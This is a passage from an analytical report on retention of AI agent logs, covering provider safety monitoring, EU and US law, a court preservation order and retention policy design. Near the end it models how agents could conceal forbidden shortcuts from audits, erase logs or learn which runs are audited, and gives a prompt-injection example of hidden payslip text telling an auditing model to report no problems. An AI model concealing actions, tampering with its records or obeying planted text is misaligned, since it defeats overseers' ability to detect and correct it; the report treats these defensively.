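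OpenAI's best argument is that although software has to read the text to find an attack, the provider's employees don't have to be able to read it, and the provider doesn't have to own the copy. The customer's staff already have permission to see the material and know what their agents were supposed to be doing, so they may also be better at recognising false alarms.

OpenAI's safety layer is designed to detect misuse without retaining enterprise data. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia considers the architecture feasible but hard for outsiders to verify. He adds that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. On his reading, Anthropic wanted to keep enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert.

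### Anthropic's change of course

On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which brought the company much closer to OpenAI's position. Customers can store the monitored data in their own cloud accounts, under their own keys and access rules. Automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic and send any flags to the customer, and Anthropic's staff don't need to review them.

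More than 100 customers helped design Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a financial-sector security group, the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, spent months on the conditions under which a major bank could use the models, including when, if ever, a person may look at the data.

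The change had more to do with who holds the data than with how long it is kept. Metz reports that business customers who use the system still have to retain prompts and outputs for 30 days. Storing them costs little. If the lender sent all 2 GB of its daily data through the system, 30 days of data would come to 60 GB and cost about $1.40 a month at AWS's ordinary storage rate, before charges for reading the data and managing keys.

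In this arrangement, "zero data retention" therefore applies only to the provider. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* suggests asking where a company stores private data, how long it keeps them and what it does with them. Under both schemes, the customer gains control of the storage and the provider's employees lose access to the content, but automated systems still read it.

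### Where the two schemes stood in November 2026

OpenAI began to roll out Private Safety Processing in September. By late November OpenAI's developer documentation listed several arrangements, all of which require the company's approval:

- With zero data retention and Private Safety Processing, the customer has to provide the storage.
- With "Private Retention", OpenAI keeps encrypted content on its own infrastructure, but its staff don't review it unless the law requires them to.
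- With "Safety Retention", OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and people may review it.

OpenAI can, after written notice, move a particular customer to either kind of retention for particular models, so its promise is less absolute than the August announcement suggested. For customers without any of these arrangements, it keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. It also keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, whatever the customer's settings, because US law requires it to report such material.

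Anthropic opened Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as a public beta on 23 November. It works on Anthropic's platform and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, with support for Microsoft's still to come. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, Anthropic still retains data for at least 30 days by default for every Mythos-class model, including the versions released in November. Eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero data retention for their internal applications until they move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but Anthropic can change or withdraw this option.

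OpenAI is also testing a stricter system, Private Inference, with a small group of companies. It runs the model inside isolated hardware so that prompts and outputs stay hidden from OpenAI even during processing. OpenAI has given no date for a wider release.

### What an outside investigator can still get

Suppose the lender uses a model under one of these schemes, and a regulator suspects that somebody has manipulated the lender's agent. The provider can no longer supply the conversation, so the regulator has to get it from the lender. Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* describes the alerts in Anthropic's system, which are called Safety Cases. Each contains details such as the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The lender's security team reads those transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

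This has some advantages. The lender also holds the approvals and the letter to the applicant, so the regulator can find the whole record in one place and knows whom to send an order to. Under the June policy, it might have had to ask a foreign company for the lender's data.

But the regulator loses an independent copy of the logs. When the provider kept its own, a prompt altered by the lender might not match the provider's copy. Now the lender controls the storage, the keys and the access rules, and its own employees decide whether an alert was a false alarm, even when the lender may be at fault. It could also destroy a key and make every record encrypted with it unreadable, and the provider would have no copy to restore them from.

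The identifiers in an alert can help a regulator notice missing transcripts. If the provider's records show that its software flagged transcripts 12, 40 and 77, and the lender produces only 12 and 77, the regulator knows to ask for 40. This works only for flagged transcripts, and it doesn't show whether the lender altered the ones it produced.

A provider could close much of this gap by keeping a salted hash of each exchange and leaving the text and the salt with the customer. The provider couldn't learn anything from the hash without the customer's help, but a regulator could use it to check the customer's copy. At 10,000 exchanges a day, the hashes would take up 320 KB each day. Neither company's announcement describes such a record.

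Attacks that involve several customers are even harder to detect and investigate. If the monitoring software scans each customer's storage separately, an attacker who spreads 20 suspicious requests over stolen accounts at ten companies leaves only two at each. In the earlier calculation, two requests raise the odds to only about 1 in 25,000. The provider would have to connect the cases through metadata, and an investigator who wanted the text of the requests would need all ten companies to cooperate. In the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues had to negotiate with only one company, yet its first selection of transcripts was incomplete.

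A customer that keeps conversations for only the required 30 days would have none left to show an investigator after a delay like the 54 days in the Medicare case.

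## How long does the law require AI logs to be kept?

The EU's AI Act classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and from 2 December 2027 most companies that supply or use such a system will have to keep its logs for at least six months. If the lender kept its agent's conversations for only 30 days, it would then be breaking the law. People often have years to bring a claim, however, so a company can face a lawsuit about the contents of a log it has lawfully deleted.

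### What a high-risk system has to record

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify when the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor it after release, and help the deployer monitor it in use.

For most systems, the article doesn't specify which data to log. The lender could reasonably conclude that it has to log each decision and the model version, but it could also argue that it needn't store the full prompt. Only remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognize faces in a crowd, have a fixed minimum. Their logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who checked the result. Even this list omits inputs that produce no match, so an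 investigator might be unable to tell why the system missed somebody.

The words "over the lifetime of the system" describe how long the system must be able to write logs. They are easy to misread as a duty to keep every entry until the system is retired, but other articles govern how long logs must be kept.

Article 12 also does not require logs to be cryptographically tamper-evident, although a blog post, *EU AI Act Article 12 takes effect August 2* (2026), reports that guidance from law firms tends to add this requirement. The article contains nothing about hashes, signatures or append-only storage. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour, which may justify some protection for the log, but it barely covers a lender that edits its own records.

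### Six months, for logs under a company's control

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs that their high-risk systems generate, as far as those logs are under their control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's intended purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) gives deployers the same duty (Sharma, *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*). A company whose system can cause harm that takes a year to appear would find it hard to justify keeping logs for only six months.

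The invented lender's 180-day window is slightly shorter than the six-month minimum. Six calendar months last 181 to 184 days, so the lender would delete each day's log one to four days too early. A 184-day window would fix this, but the log would still be gone by the time the applicant complained on day 200.

If the lender is a bank, it may need to keep the logs longer. Financial institutions covered by EU rules on internal governance must keep them as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires, and retention periods vary from one law to another.

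The words "under their control" matter when several companies hold parts of the record. If the lender built its agent on a rented model, the lender is normally both provider and deployer of the lending system, and the model supplier is neither. The supplier therefore doesn't usually breach Article 19 by promising zero data retention, but the lender has to make its own copy of whatever it must keep. If the lender buys a finished system that runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may control most of the log. The AI Act doesn't define control, so the lender and vendor should agree in their contract who keeps which records.

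A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure is the limit.

Many companies may be unprepared. Sharma, who has assessed about a dozen organisations that use AI, found that most medium-sized companies had retention policies but often couldn't prove that the policies covered their AI systems or that anyone knew how to retrieve the logs. That is a small sample, and he runs such assessments for a living, but a lender that has never tried to retrieve an old log has little reason to assume it can.

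Under Article 18, providers must keep some other records available to the authorities for much longer, until ten years after the system goes on the market. These are the technical documentation, the documents of the quality management system and the declaration of conformity. An investigator in year nine could use them to learn how the lending system was supposed to work and what tests it had passed, but not what income the agent read on a particular day.

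### The new dates

The duties in Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026.

Systems on the AI Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes credit, recruitment and policing, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.

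The Omnibus did not change the wording of the four articles, but it allows exceptions. For AI in regulated products, the European Commission may limit several of the provider's duties, including logging and log retention, where the product's own safety law protects people at least as well. Machinery is no longer covered by the main regime, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

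If a company put a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin, the rules apply only once the system's design changes significantly. A lender that launches its agent in November 2027 and never redesigns it could therefore avoid the six-month rule indefinitely. Most AI agents change too often for this exemption to last, though people will probably argue about which changes are significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

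### Standards for logging

Companies that want more detail than Article 12 gives will have to wait for two standards.

The European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) is writing the standard that interprets the AI Act, titled *AI trustworthiness framework*. In May 2026 the draft reached the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment on it. CEN plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027, about six months before the logging duties begin. If the EU then cites it in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act.

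If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the draft requires logs to be kept until people can identify the harm and attribute it. This is a much better rule than a fixed number of months because it accounts for the delay between an act and its discovery. But it is harder to apply, since the provider has to estimate that delay before anything has gone wrong. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm even if the person affected doesn't know about it, so logs for a hiring system that discriminated in ways its victims couldn't see might have to be kept for years.

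Under the draft's more modest definition of traceability, the logs have to support a "sufficient account" of how the system was functioning, so that an authority or the provider can check that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet that test without explaining why the system refused a particular applicant.

The other standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), has a wider scope. Members of the two international bodies voted on a draft between November 2025 and February 2026. The draft describes common logging capabilities and a model of the information to record, for use alongside a risk management system. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from Germany's standards body, lists the European version as a final draft, and CEN's *Artificial intelligence* gives its planned publication date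 as June 2027.

### Retention periods elsewhere

Outside the EU, the rules that affect AI logs mostly come from older laws about employment, credit, securities and networks.

| Rule | What a company must keep | For how long | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Logs of high-risk systems | At least six months | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | The provider's technical documentation | Ten years | The same dates |
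| California's employment discrimination rules | Data from automated employment decisions | Four years | In force since 1 October 2025 |
| US Regulation B | Information used to evaluate a credit application | 25 months for consumer credit | In force |
| US Rule 17a-4 | A broker-dealer's business records | Three or six years for most | In force |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Network logs | At least six months | In force since June 2017 |
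| New York's RAISE Act | A large developer's safety documents | No period for logs of daily use | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

California has the most direct rule, which requires employers to keep "automated-decision system data" for four years after making the record or the personnel decision, whichever is later. The term covers the system's inputs and outputs, as well as data used to customise the system for that employer. If an AI agent rejects a job applicant in California, the employer must keep much of what an investigator would need, although the rule doesn't explicitly require a copy of the model.

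Regulation B, which implements the US law against discrimination in lending, requires lenders to keep applications, and any other recorded information they used to evaluate them, until 25 months after they notify the applicant of their decision. If the refused applicant had lived in Ohio, the lender would still have needed on day 200 to hold the income figure its agent used.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 applies to an AI agent when it does work that a broker must keep records of, such as writing to clients. Brokers once had to keep electronic records on write-once storage, but amendments adopted in October 2022 let them instead use a system with a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion. The system must be able to re-create the original record if someone changes or deletes it during the retention period, so a pruned log would not comply.

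China's six-month requirement applies to network logs in general, and the law doesn't specify that these include prompts and outputs. A narrower rule on labelling AI-generated content has applied since September 2025. If a user asks for content without a visible label, the service may provide it but must log who received it and keep that log for at least six months.

New York's RAISE Act, which is sometimes listed with these laws, covers developers of the most capable models. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required them to keep detailed records of safety tests for as long as a model was deployed and for five years afterwards. Later amendments rewrote much of the act to resemble California's law on frontier models. Neither version sets how long a lender must keep records of its agent's decisions.

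### Claims that outlast the log

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone harmed by a defective product has three years to sue from when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts this expiry period.

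Suppose software that sets insulin doses makes an error in its second year on the market, and a patient learns in the fourth year that the error damaged her kidneys. She can sue until the seventh year, but a provider that kept logs for only six months would have deleted the record of the error long before she knew she had a case.

Under the directive, if the claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose the relevant evidence it has. If the provider refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the provider proves otherwise.

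The outcome is less clear if the provider deleted the log on schedule, because a deleted log is arguably no longer at its disposal. The directive has no express rule for this case, so national courts will have to decide. The patient may still be able to rely on another presumption, under which a court must presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks the logging capability the law requires. That example covers software that can't write a log, but not necessarily a provider that wrote one and deleted it too early.

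The refused loan applicant can't claim under the directive, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. She would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law, where deadlines vary by country. In Germany, a claim for damages under the GDPR normally expires three years after the end of the year in which she learned of the breach and who was responsible.

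| Record | The company may delete it after | Possible claim | Deadline for the claim | Does deletion come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of a high-risk system in Germany | Six months | Damages under the GDPR | Three years from the end of the year in which the person learned of the breach | Yes, by at least two and a half years |
| Log of a high-risk system in the EU | Six months | Product liability | Three years from discovery, and at most 10 or 25 years from the product's release | Yes, possibly by many years |
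| Log of a system that the EU's AI Office supervises | Six months | A fine under the AI Act | Five years from the breach | Yes, by four and a half years |
| US consumer credit application | 25 months | Discrimination in lending | Five years from the violation | Yes, by almost three years |
| California employment decision | Four years | Employment discrimination | Three years to complain to the state, then one year to sue after it gives permission | Usually not |

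The six-month figures apply only if no other law requires a longer period and six months suits the system's purpose. The Omnibus gave the five-year limit to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for the Act. If a breach is continuing, the five years begin when it stops. In 2033, the office could therefore be investigating conduct from 2029 with almost none of the original logs.

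California lengthened its retention period to match the time people have to complain and sue. An employer there that has notice of a complaint must also keep the relevant records until the case is over. Regulation B has a similar rule for lenders that learn of an investigation or a lawsuit.

Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to an explanation of the role an AI system played in certain decisions that seriously affect them, including credit decisions, but it sets no deadline for requesting one. A lender might therefore owe an applicant an explanation 200 days after the decision, when it has already lawfully deleted the material it would need to write one.

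Deleting logs can also hurt the company. Under EU equality law, if an applicant presents facts that suggest sex or race discrimination in access to services, the lender has to prove that there was none. A lender that has deleted its log will struggle to do so, even if its agent treated everybody fairly.

### The order that stopped OpenAI deleting chats

A court order to stop deleting data overrides a company's retention periods. The best-known such order for AI logs came in *The New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, filed in late 2023. The newspaper and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's past outputs to find out how often it had reproduced their articles. OpenAI normally removes a chat from its systems within 30 days after a user deletes it.

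The publishers raised this with the court in January 2025. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to order wholesale preservation and asked OpenAI whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected to keeping everything, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered the company to preserve and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, whatever the reason. She noted that OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would save any of this data without an order, and that the publishers' figures suggested the volume was significant.

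The order came 111 days after the January hearing. Because chats were erased 30 days after users deleted them, the order could have saved those deleted from about mid-April onwards, but those deleted in roughly the first 80 days after the hearing were probably gone.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the preservation order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most customers who used OpenAI's API. It didn't cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or customers with zero data retention, who had no stored data to preserve.

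OpenAI called the demand an overreach that conflicted with its promises to users. It stored the data separately and limited access to a small legal and security team. When asked whether the order violated the GDPR, the company said only that it had to follow the law and that the demand didn't meet OpenAI's privacy standards.

The objection is serious because the order preserved, for months, conversations that millions of people uninvolved in the lawsuit had deleted, and these may have included medical or family matters. But the publishers also had a serious argument. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he found it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

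If that is right, the remaining chats are a biased sample. Suppose 1% of all chats reproduce an article, and users delete half of those but only a tenth of the others. Then only about 0.56% of the remaining chats reproduce an article. Nobody knows the true deletion rates, and people delete chats for many other reasons, but finding out required keeping some of the deleted chats.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days. The two sides negotiated the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to about 90 website domains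 that the publishers had named, wherever the users were.

This narrower hold affected far fewer people than the original order. The publishers could ask for it only after they had identified the accounts that interested them.

### The dispute over missing chats

The dispute over what OpenAI had deleted or withheld continued after the order ended. In March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), Wang told the company to produce 88 million output logs that predated its filter against reproducing protected books and articles. She postponed deciding whether to punish OpenAI.

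The publishers asked for sanctions again on 9 July, alleging that OpenAI destroyed millions of chat histories and misled the court about its ability to search its data (Crane-Newman, *Newspaper groups seek 'serious sanctions' against OpenAI*). Crane-Newman writes for the *New York Daily News*, one of the plaintiffs, and the key testimony is redacted from the public filing. An OpenAI spokesman called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the *New York Times* of trying to invade users' privacy (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026). OpenAI filed its opposition on 14 August, denying that it had violated a preservation order or misrepresented what it could search (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026).

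News Plaintiffs' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (2026) asks the court to stop OpenAI from relying on a sample of 20 million chats. It also asks the court to find that the logs contain, or would have shown, substantial and systematic copying of the publishers' work. If the court agreed, OpenAI's failure to keep the missing records would count against it.

### When a court can punish the loss of a log

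Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a US federal court can sanction a company for losing a log only if the company should have preserved it for a lawsuit, lost it because it failed to take reasonable steps, and can't restore or replace it from another source.

The duty to preserve begins when the company can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit, which may be long before anyone files one. If the lender deletes the applicant's record on day 180 and first hears from her on day 200, it probably can't be sanctioned under Rule 37(e), unless it already had another reason to expect a lawsuit. If her lawyer writes on day 150 threatening to sue and the automatic deletion still runs on day 180, the lender risks sanctions.

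The consequences for the lender depend on its intentions. If the loss harms her case, the court may order whatever is needed to repair the damage but no more. It could, for example, let her tell the jury about the missing record, or stop the lender from using related evidence. The court can tell the jury to assume that the record was unfavourable to the lender, or decide the case against the lender outright, only if it finds that the lender meant to deprive her of the evidence. Even gross carelessness isn't enough for the court to do either.

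To keep OpenAI from using the sample of chats, the publishers rely partly on the milder provision of this rule, which requires them to show harm but not intent. They also invoke Rule 37(b), which lets a court punish a party that disobeys an order to provide evidence. So it matters a great deal whether OpenAI violated an order or only let its normal deletion run.

A court can infer intent from how a company sets up deletion. In a dispute over its app store, Google had a duty to preserve evidence but let employees decide whether to save one-to-one chat messages, which otherwise disappeared after 24 hours. The judge found in 2023 that Google had failed in that duty, and later told the jury it could infer that the deleted messages would have been unfavourable to the company. Google lost the case. An AI operator that noticed an incident and left its log on a short automatic deletion schedule would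 run a similar risk.

The committee that drafted the current Rule 37(e) noted that a company with an independent duty to keep a record, such as a statutory retention period, didn't necessarily have to preserve it for a particular lawsuit. A US lender that deleted an application after six months instead of 25 would violate Regulation B, but under Rule 37(e) the applicant would still have to show that the lender should have anticipated her claim.

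Copies held elsewhere can protect both sides. If the applicant has kept a signed receipt with the full record, the court can treat the lost entry as replaced.

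## What should a retention policy for an autonomous system's audit trail decide?

Legal minimums such as the AI Act's six months leave most of a retention policy to the lender, including who may delete a record, who keeps the keys and what should interrupt a scheduled deletion. The lender should decide all this before the agent handles its first application, because people will reasonably distrust a rule written after a complaint arrived.

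### What existing guidance leaves open

The 2026 Singapore Consensus calls for agents' actions to remain reconstructible after execution, but its auditability principle gives no retention period and doesn't mention deletion. Elsewhere it advises cloud platforms to clear each session's state and memory when the session ends. This stops one session from contaminating the next, but before the session closes, the deployer has to copy anything an investigator might want.

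NIST's work on AI agents is at an earlier stage and does not yet set a retention period or a rule for deletion. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a project for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems with industry. The project would examine how to trace an action to the agent that took it and then to the person who delegated the authority, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. NIST (2026) asked the public a set of questions about auditing, and Galluzzo (2026) reports over 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now offers a summary of the comments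 and invites more.

Microsoft's *Record Retention Policy for AI Governance Artifacts* requires keeping audit entries and approvals for at least three years, incident reports for five, and each version of an agent's rules for the agent's lifetime plus three years. It forbids deletion during an investigation or legal hold, and it requires a record of who deleted what and when.

Microsoft's schedule keeps session snapshots and traces for only 90 days, so an investigator in year two may find the entry for an action without the material needed to explain it. It also keeps deletion records for only one year, after which nobody can tell an expired entry from a destroyed one. Microsoft doesn't specify who authorises or witnesses a deletion, how to replace keys or test restoration, what happens if a vendor closes, or who pays. An operator should also check the schedule's legal references, since it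 attributes the AI Act's retention period to Article 12, which sets none.

### Which events and artefacts to log

By default, it is better to log everything and sort it, as it is written, into classes that the lender can delete separately. The classes are the full record of each decision, a 2 KB extract of that record, the rules and tool descriptions that many decisions share, and the hashes. If the lender writes everything to one stream instead, it has to keep bank statements and version numbers for the same period. If it logs only the agent's actions, the log stays small but can't show what the agent read.

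Each record should include at least the details that *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses to describe an action: whose authority the agent used and through whom it passed, the operation, its target and arguments, the limits of the permission, the time and session, and where the information behind the action came from. The lender should also log calls that its controls blocked, because repeated attempts can be an early sign of trouble.

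The policy needs an extra rule for work shared between several agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that planning is then spread over many contexts and handoffs, so no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning. If the lender's agent asks another company's agent to check an applicant's income, and that company deletes its log after 30 days, the lender should copy the full exchange on the day it happens and file it under the application's case number.

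### How long to keep each class, and from when

Under the heavier-tailed delay model, keeping full records for two years instead of one would let the lender answer about 26 more of its 400 complaints a year, but it would also mean holding the bank statements behind another 3.65 million applications. One year is a reasonable default for this lender's full records, with the extracts kept longer.

The event that starts the retention period matters as much as the period's length. A loan applicant can't complain until the lender tells her the result, so the period for her record should start with the decision letter, even though the date of the entry is the easiest to check. For an item that several records share, such as a lending rule, the lender should count from the item's last use and keep it at least as long as any record that refers to it. If the lender used a rule for three years but counted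 a one-year period from its adoption, it would delete the rule while the agent was still applying it.

For a dispute, the retention period should start when the case closes. Some cases never formally close, so the lender should review any that have been inactive for a year.

### Who holds the log, the keys and the power to delete

Holding everything itself is cheapest for the lender, but it gives outsiders the least reason to trust the log. A sensible default is for a storage company to hold the encrypted records, the lender's security department to hold the keys, and an outside witness to hold the checkpoints. The department that runs the agent holds none of these, though it can ask to read a record.

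People can delete a log without using a delete command. They can destroy a key, shorten the retention window, change a clock, close the storage account or stop paying for it. The policy should treat all of these as deletions.

For logs that matter to compliance, AWS recommends Object Lock in Compliance mode, a storage setting that prevents even the account's owner from deleting a file before its set date. Closing the account still removes everything in it. Because the lock also blocks early erasure, the lender needs crypto-shredding, which means encrypting each applicant's records with a separate key and destroying that key to make them unreadable. Anyone who controls the keys can effectively delete records, so destroying a key should require two people.

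The teams that set retention periods are often also responsible for the budget, and they are under pressure to cut it. Help Net Security reports that two thirds of the companies in Dynatrace's survey said their logging now costs more than it is worth.

Cost teams see the storage bill every month but rarely hear about complaints that nobody could answer. If the lender cut its full records from a year to 180 days, it would save less than $10 a month in storage and lose the full record in about 44 of its 400 complaints a year, even under the more favourable delay model. The cost team should therefore be able to propose cuts, but only make them if the people who handle complaints, legal claims and security agree. Investigators would be tempted to keep everything, so the lender's privacy officer should be able to refuse an extension.

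### Why the agent must not control its own record

Separate software should record the agent's messages and tool calls in the log, so the agent needs no permission to write, change or delete entries. An agent with that permission could do damage without any bad intent. If told to free up disk space, for example, it might delete old audit logs because they are the largest files nobody has opened for months.

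If a log keeps only its newest 10 GB, anyone with permission to append can remove all earlier records by adding 10 GB of junk. The lender should therefore delete records by age rather than by log size, and have the recorder raise an alarm when an agent suddenly writes far more than usual.

Gans and Holden (2026) give a more general argument in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, a theoretical working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) that has not yet been peer-reviewed. In their model, an agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one, and decides how much effort to put into hiding the unauthorised one. The provider sets the chance of an audit and the sanction. The agent knows the chance of an audit and picks the option that benefits it most.

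Auditing can backfire. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forbidden shortcut is worth 4 points to the agent, and that it loses 10 points if an auditor catches it. If the agent hides the shortcut, it loses 2 points, but the chance that an audit finds the shortcut falls from 100% to 10%.

| Chance of an audit | Expected cost of acting openly | Expected cost of hiding it | What the agent does | Chance of getting caught |
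|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 2.2 | Takes the shortcut openly | 20% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 2.5 | Takes the shortcut and hides it | 5% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 3.0 | Takes the shortcut and hides it | 10% |

Raising the audit rate from 20% to 50% makes hiding worthwhile for this agent, so the auditors catch it less often. The higher rate does deter other agents, such as one that gains only 2.3 points from the shortcut and would take it at the 20% rate. An operator that finds fewer violations after increasing its audits therefore can't assume its agents have improved.

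A larger sanction can help. In the example, auditing makes hiding unprofitable once

audit rate ≥ (gain − cost of hiding) / (chance that the evidence survives × sanction)

With a sanction of 100 points, the audit rate is (4 − 2) / (0.1 × 100), or 20%. With 1,000 points, it is 2%. Gans and Holden point out that a provider writes its agent's training objective and so can set sanctions far larger than a person could pay, which should allow audits to be rare.

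The formula fails if the agent can erase the evidence completely. The chance that the evidence survives is then zero, and no audit rate or sanction is high enough to deter the agent as long as the gain exceeds what it loses by erasing the evidence. This applies to an agent that can delete its own log. A record that expires before anyone audits it has much the same effect, although the agent did nothing to remove it.

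Rare audits also fail if the agent can find out which runs the auditors will check. If it could learn this by giving up 1 point, it would take the 4-point shortcut only in runs it knew would not be audited, and no audit rate below 75% would stop it, whatever the sanction. The lender should therefore choose which decisions to audit after the agent has made them, which it can do only while it still has the records.

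Gans and Holden apply the model to the Hugging Face attack. In their reading, the evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it, and the failures lay in the incentives. Most of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The agents received no credit for stopping, and the disqualification they feared could only take away their credit for the task. An unauthorised attempt was therefore never worse than giving up, though it could have been if the agents had received credit for stopping.

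The model's main weakness is its assumption that agents understand their chances of being audited and respond to sanctions as intended. Gans and Holden concede that a sanction on paper may not change how an agent ranks its actions. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* adds that Gans and Holden didn't test their proposed controls in a working company. The case for keeping agents away from their logs is strong even if the model is wrong, because withholding the permission has very little downside.

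### What should suspend deletion

If an employee has to place each hold by hand, a busy or embarrassed one may leave it too late. The system should instead suspend deletion as soon as one of these events occurs:

- A complaint holds the applicant's record, the rules and other material it refers to, and a random 100 decisions from the same week for comparison.
- A legal claim, or a credible threat of one, holds the same records and any others that the lender's lawyers identify.
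- An incident holds everything from the agents involved and from any others that share their model or tools, until investigators can narrow it down.
- An alert from a monitor holds the flagged record until a person has reviewed it.

False alarms make the last rule take up a lot of reviewers' time. If each case takes 45 minutes, flagging one decision in a thousand keeps one reviewer busy full time, and flagging one in a hundred would take about ten reviewers. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, find a similar problem in a theoretical model of a regulator and a firm. When people have to review what AI flags, a partial investment in monitoring can create congestion instead of deterrence, and the rate of false alarms matters as much as the rate of detection.

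A backlog shouldn't cause a hold to lapse, because a few thousand held records take up less than a gigabyte. For confirmed cases, the lender could follow Microsoft, which extends retention until one year after an investigation ends. Lifting a hold early should require consent from someone outside the department under investigation.

### Authorising and witnessing deletion

Routine deletion should run automatically under the rule in the log, after a week's notice, and the witness should check the result. Asking a manager to approve every nightly deletion would achieve little, since nobody can check 10,000 records before signing.

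People should approve the exceptions, such as an erasure request, the destruction of a key or a change to the rule. The lender could name three people from privacy, legal and security, and require approval from any two. This lets the work continue when one is away and prevents any of them from deleting evidence alone. Two could still collude, so the witness should receive the request before they act on it. The lender should keep deletion records, which explain why content is missing, for as long as it keeps the hashes of that content.

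### Who may read the log

If all staff can read the log, faults are easier to find, but an employee can also look up a neighbour's debts. By default, staff should be able to search extracts with the names removed, and open a full record only with a case number. The system should log who opened it and why. An applicant should be able to get her own record, and an outside investigator should get a temporary copy that nobody can alter.

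AI systems that read the log need tighter limits, because an attacker could use false log entries to steer an agent that acts on what it reads, as Help Net Security warns. An applicant could hide white text in a payslip instructing any model that audits the log to report no problems. An AI reviewer should therefore be able to read records and write findings, but have no tools that could release a hold or delete anything. The lending agent should have no access to the list of decisions selected for audit.

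### Replacing keys, formats and algorithms over ten years

If the lender starts its log in December 2026 and keeps hashes for ten years, the first hashes must remain convincing evidence until December 2036. Few companies could rely on the same keys, software and cryptographic algorithms for that long.

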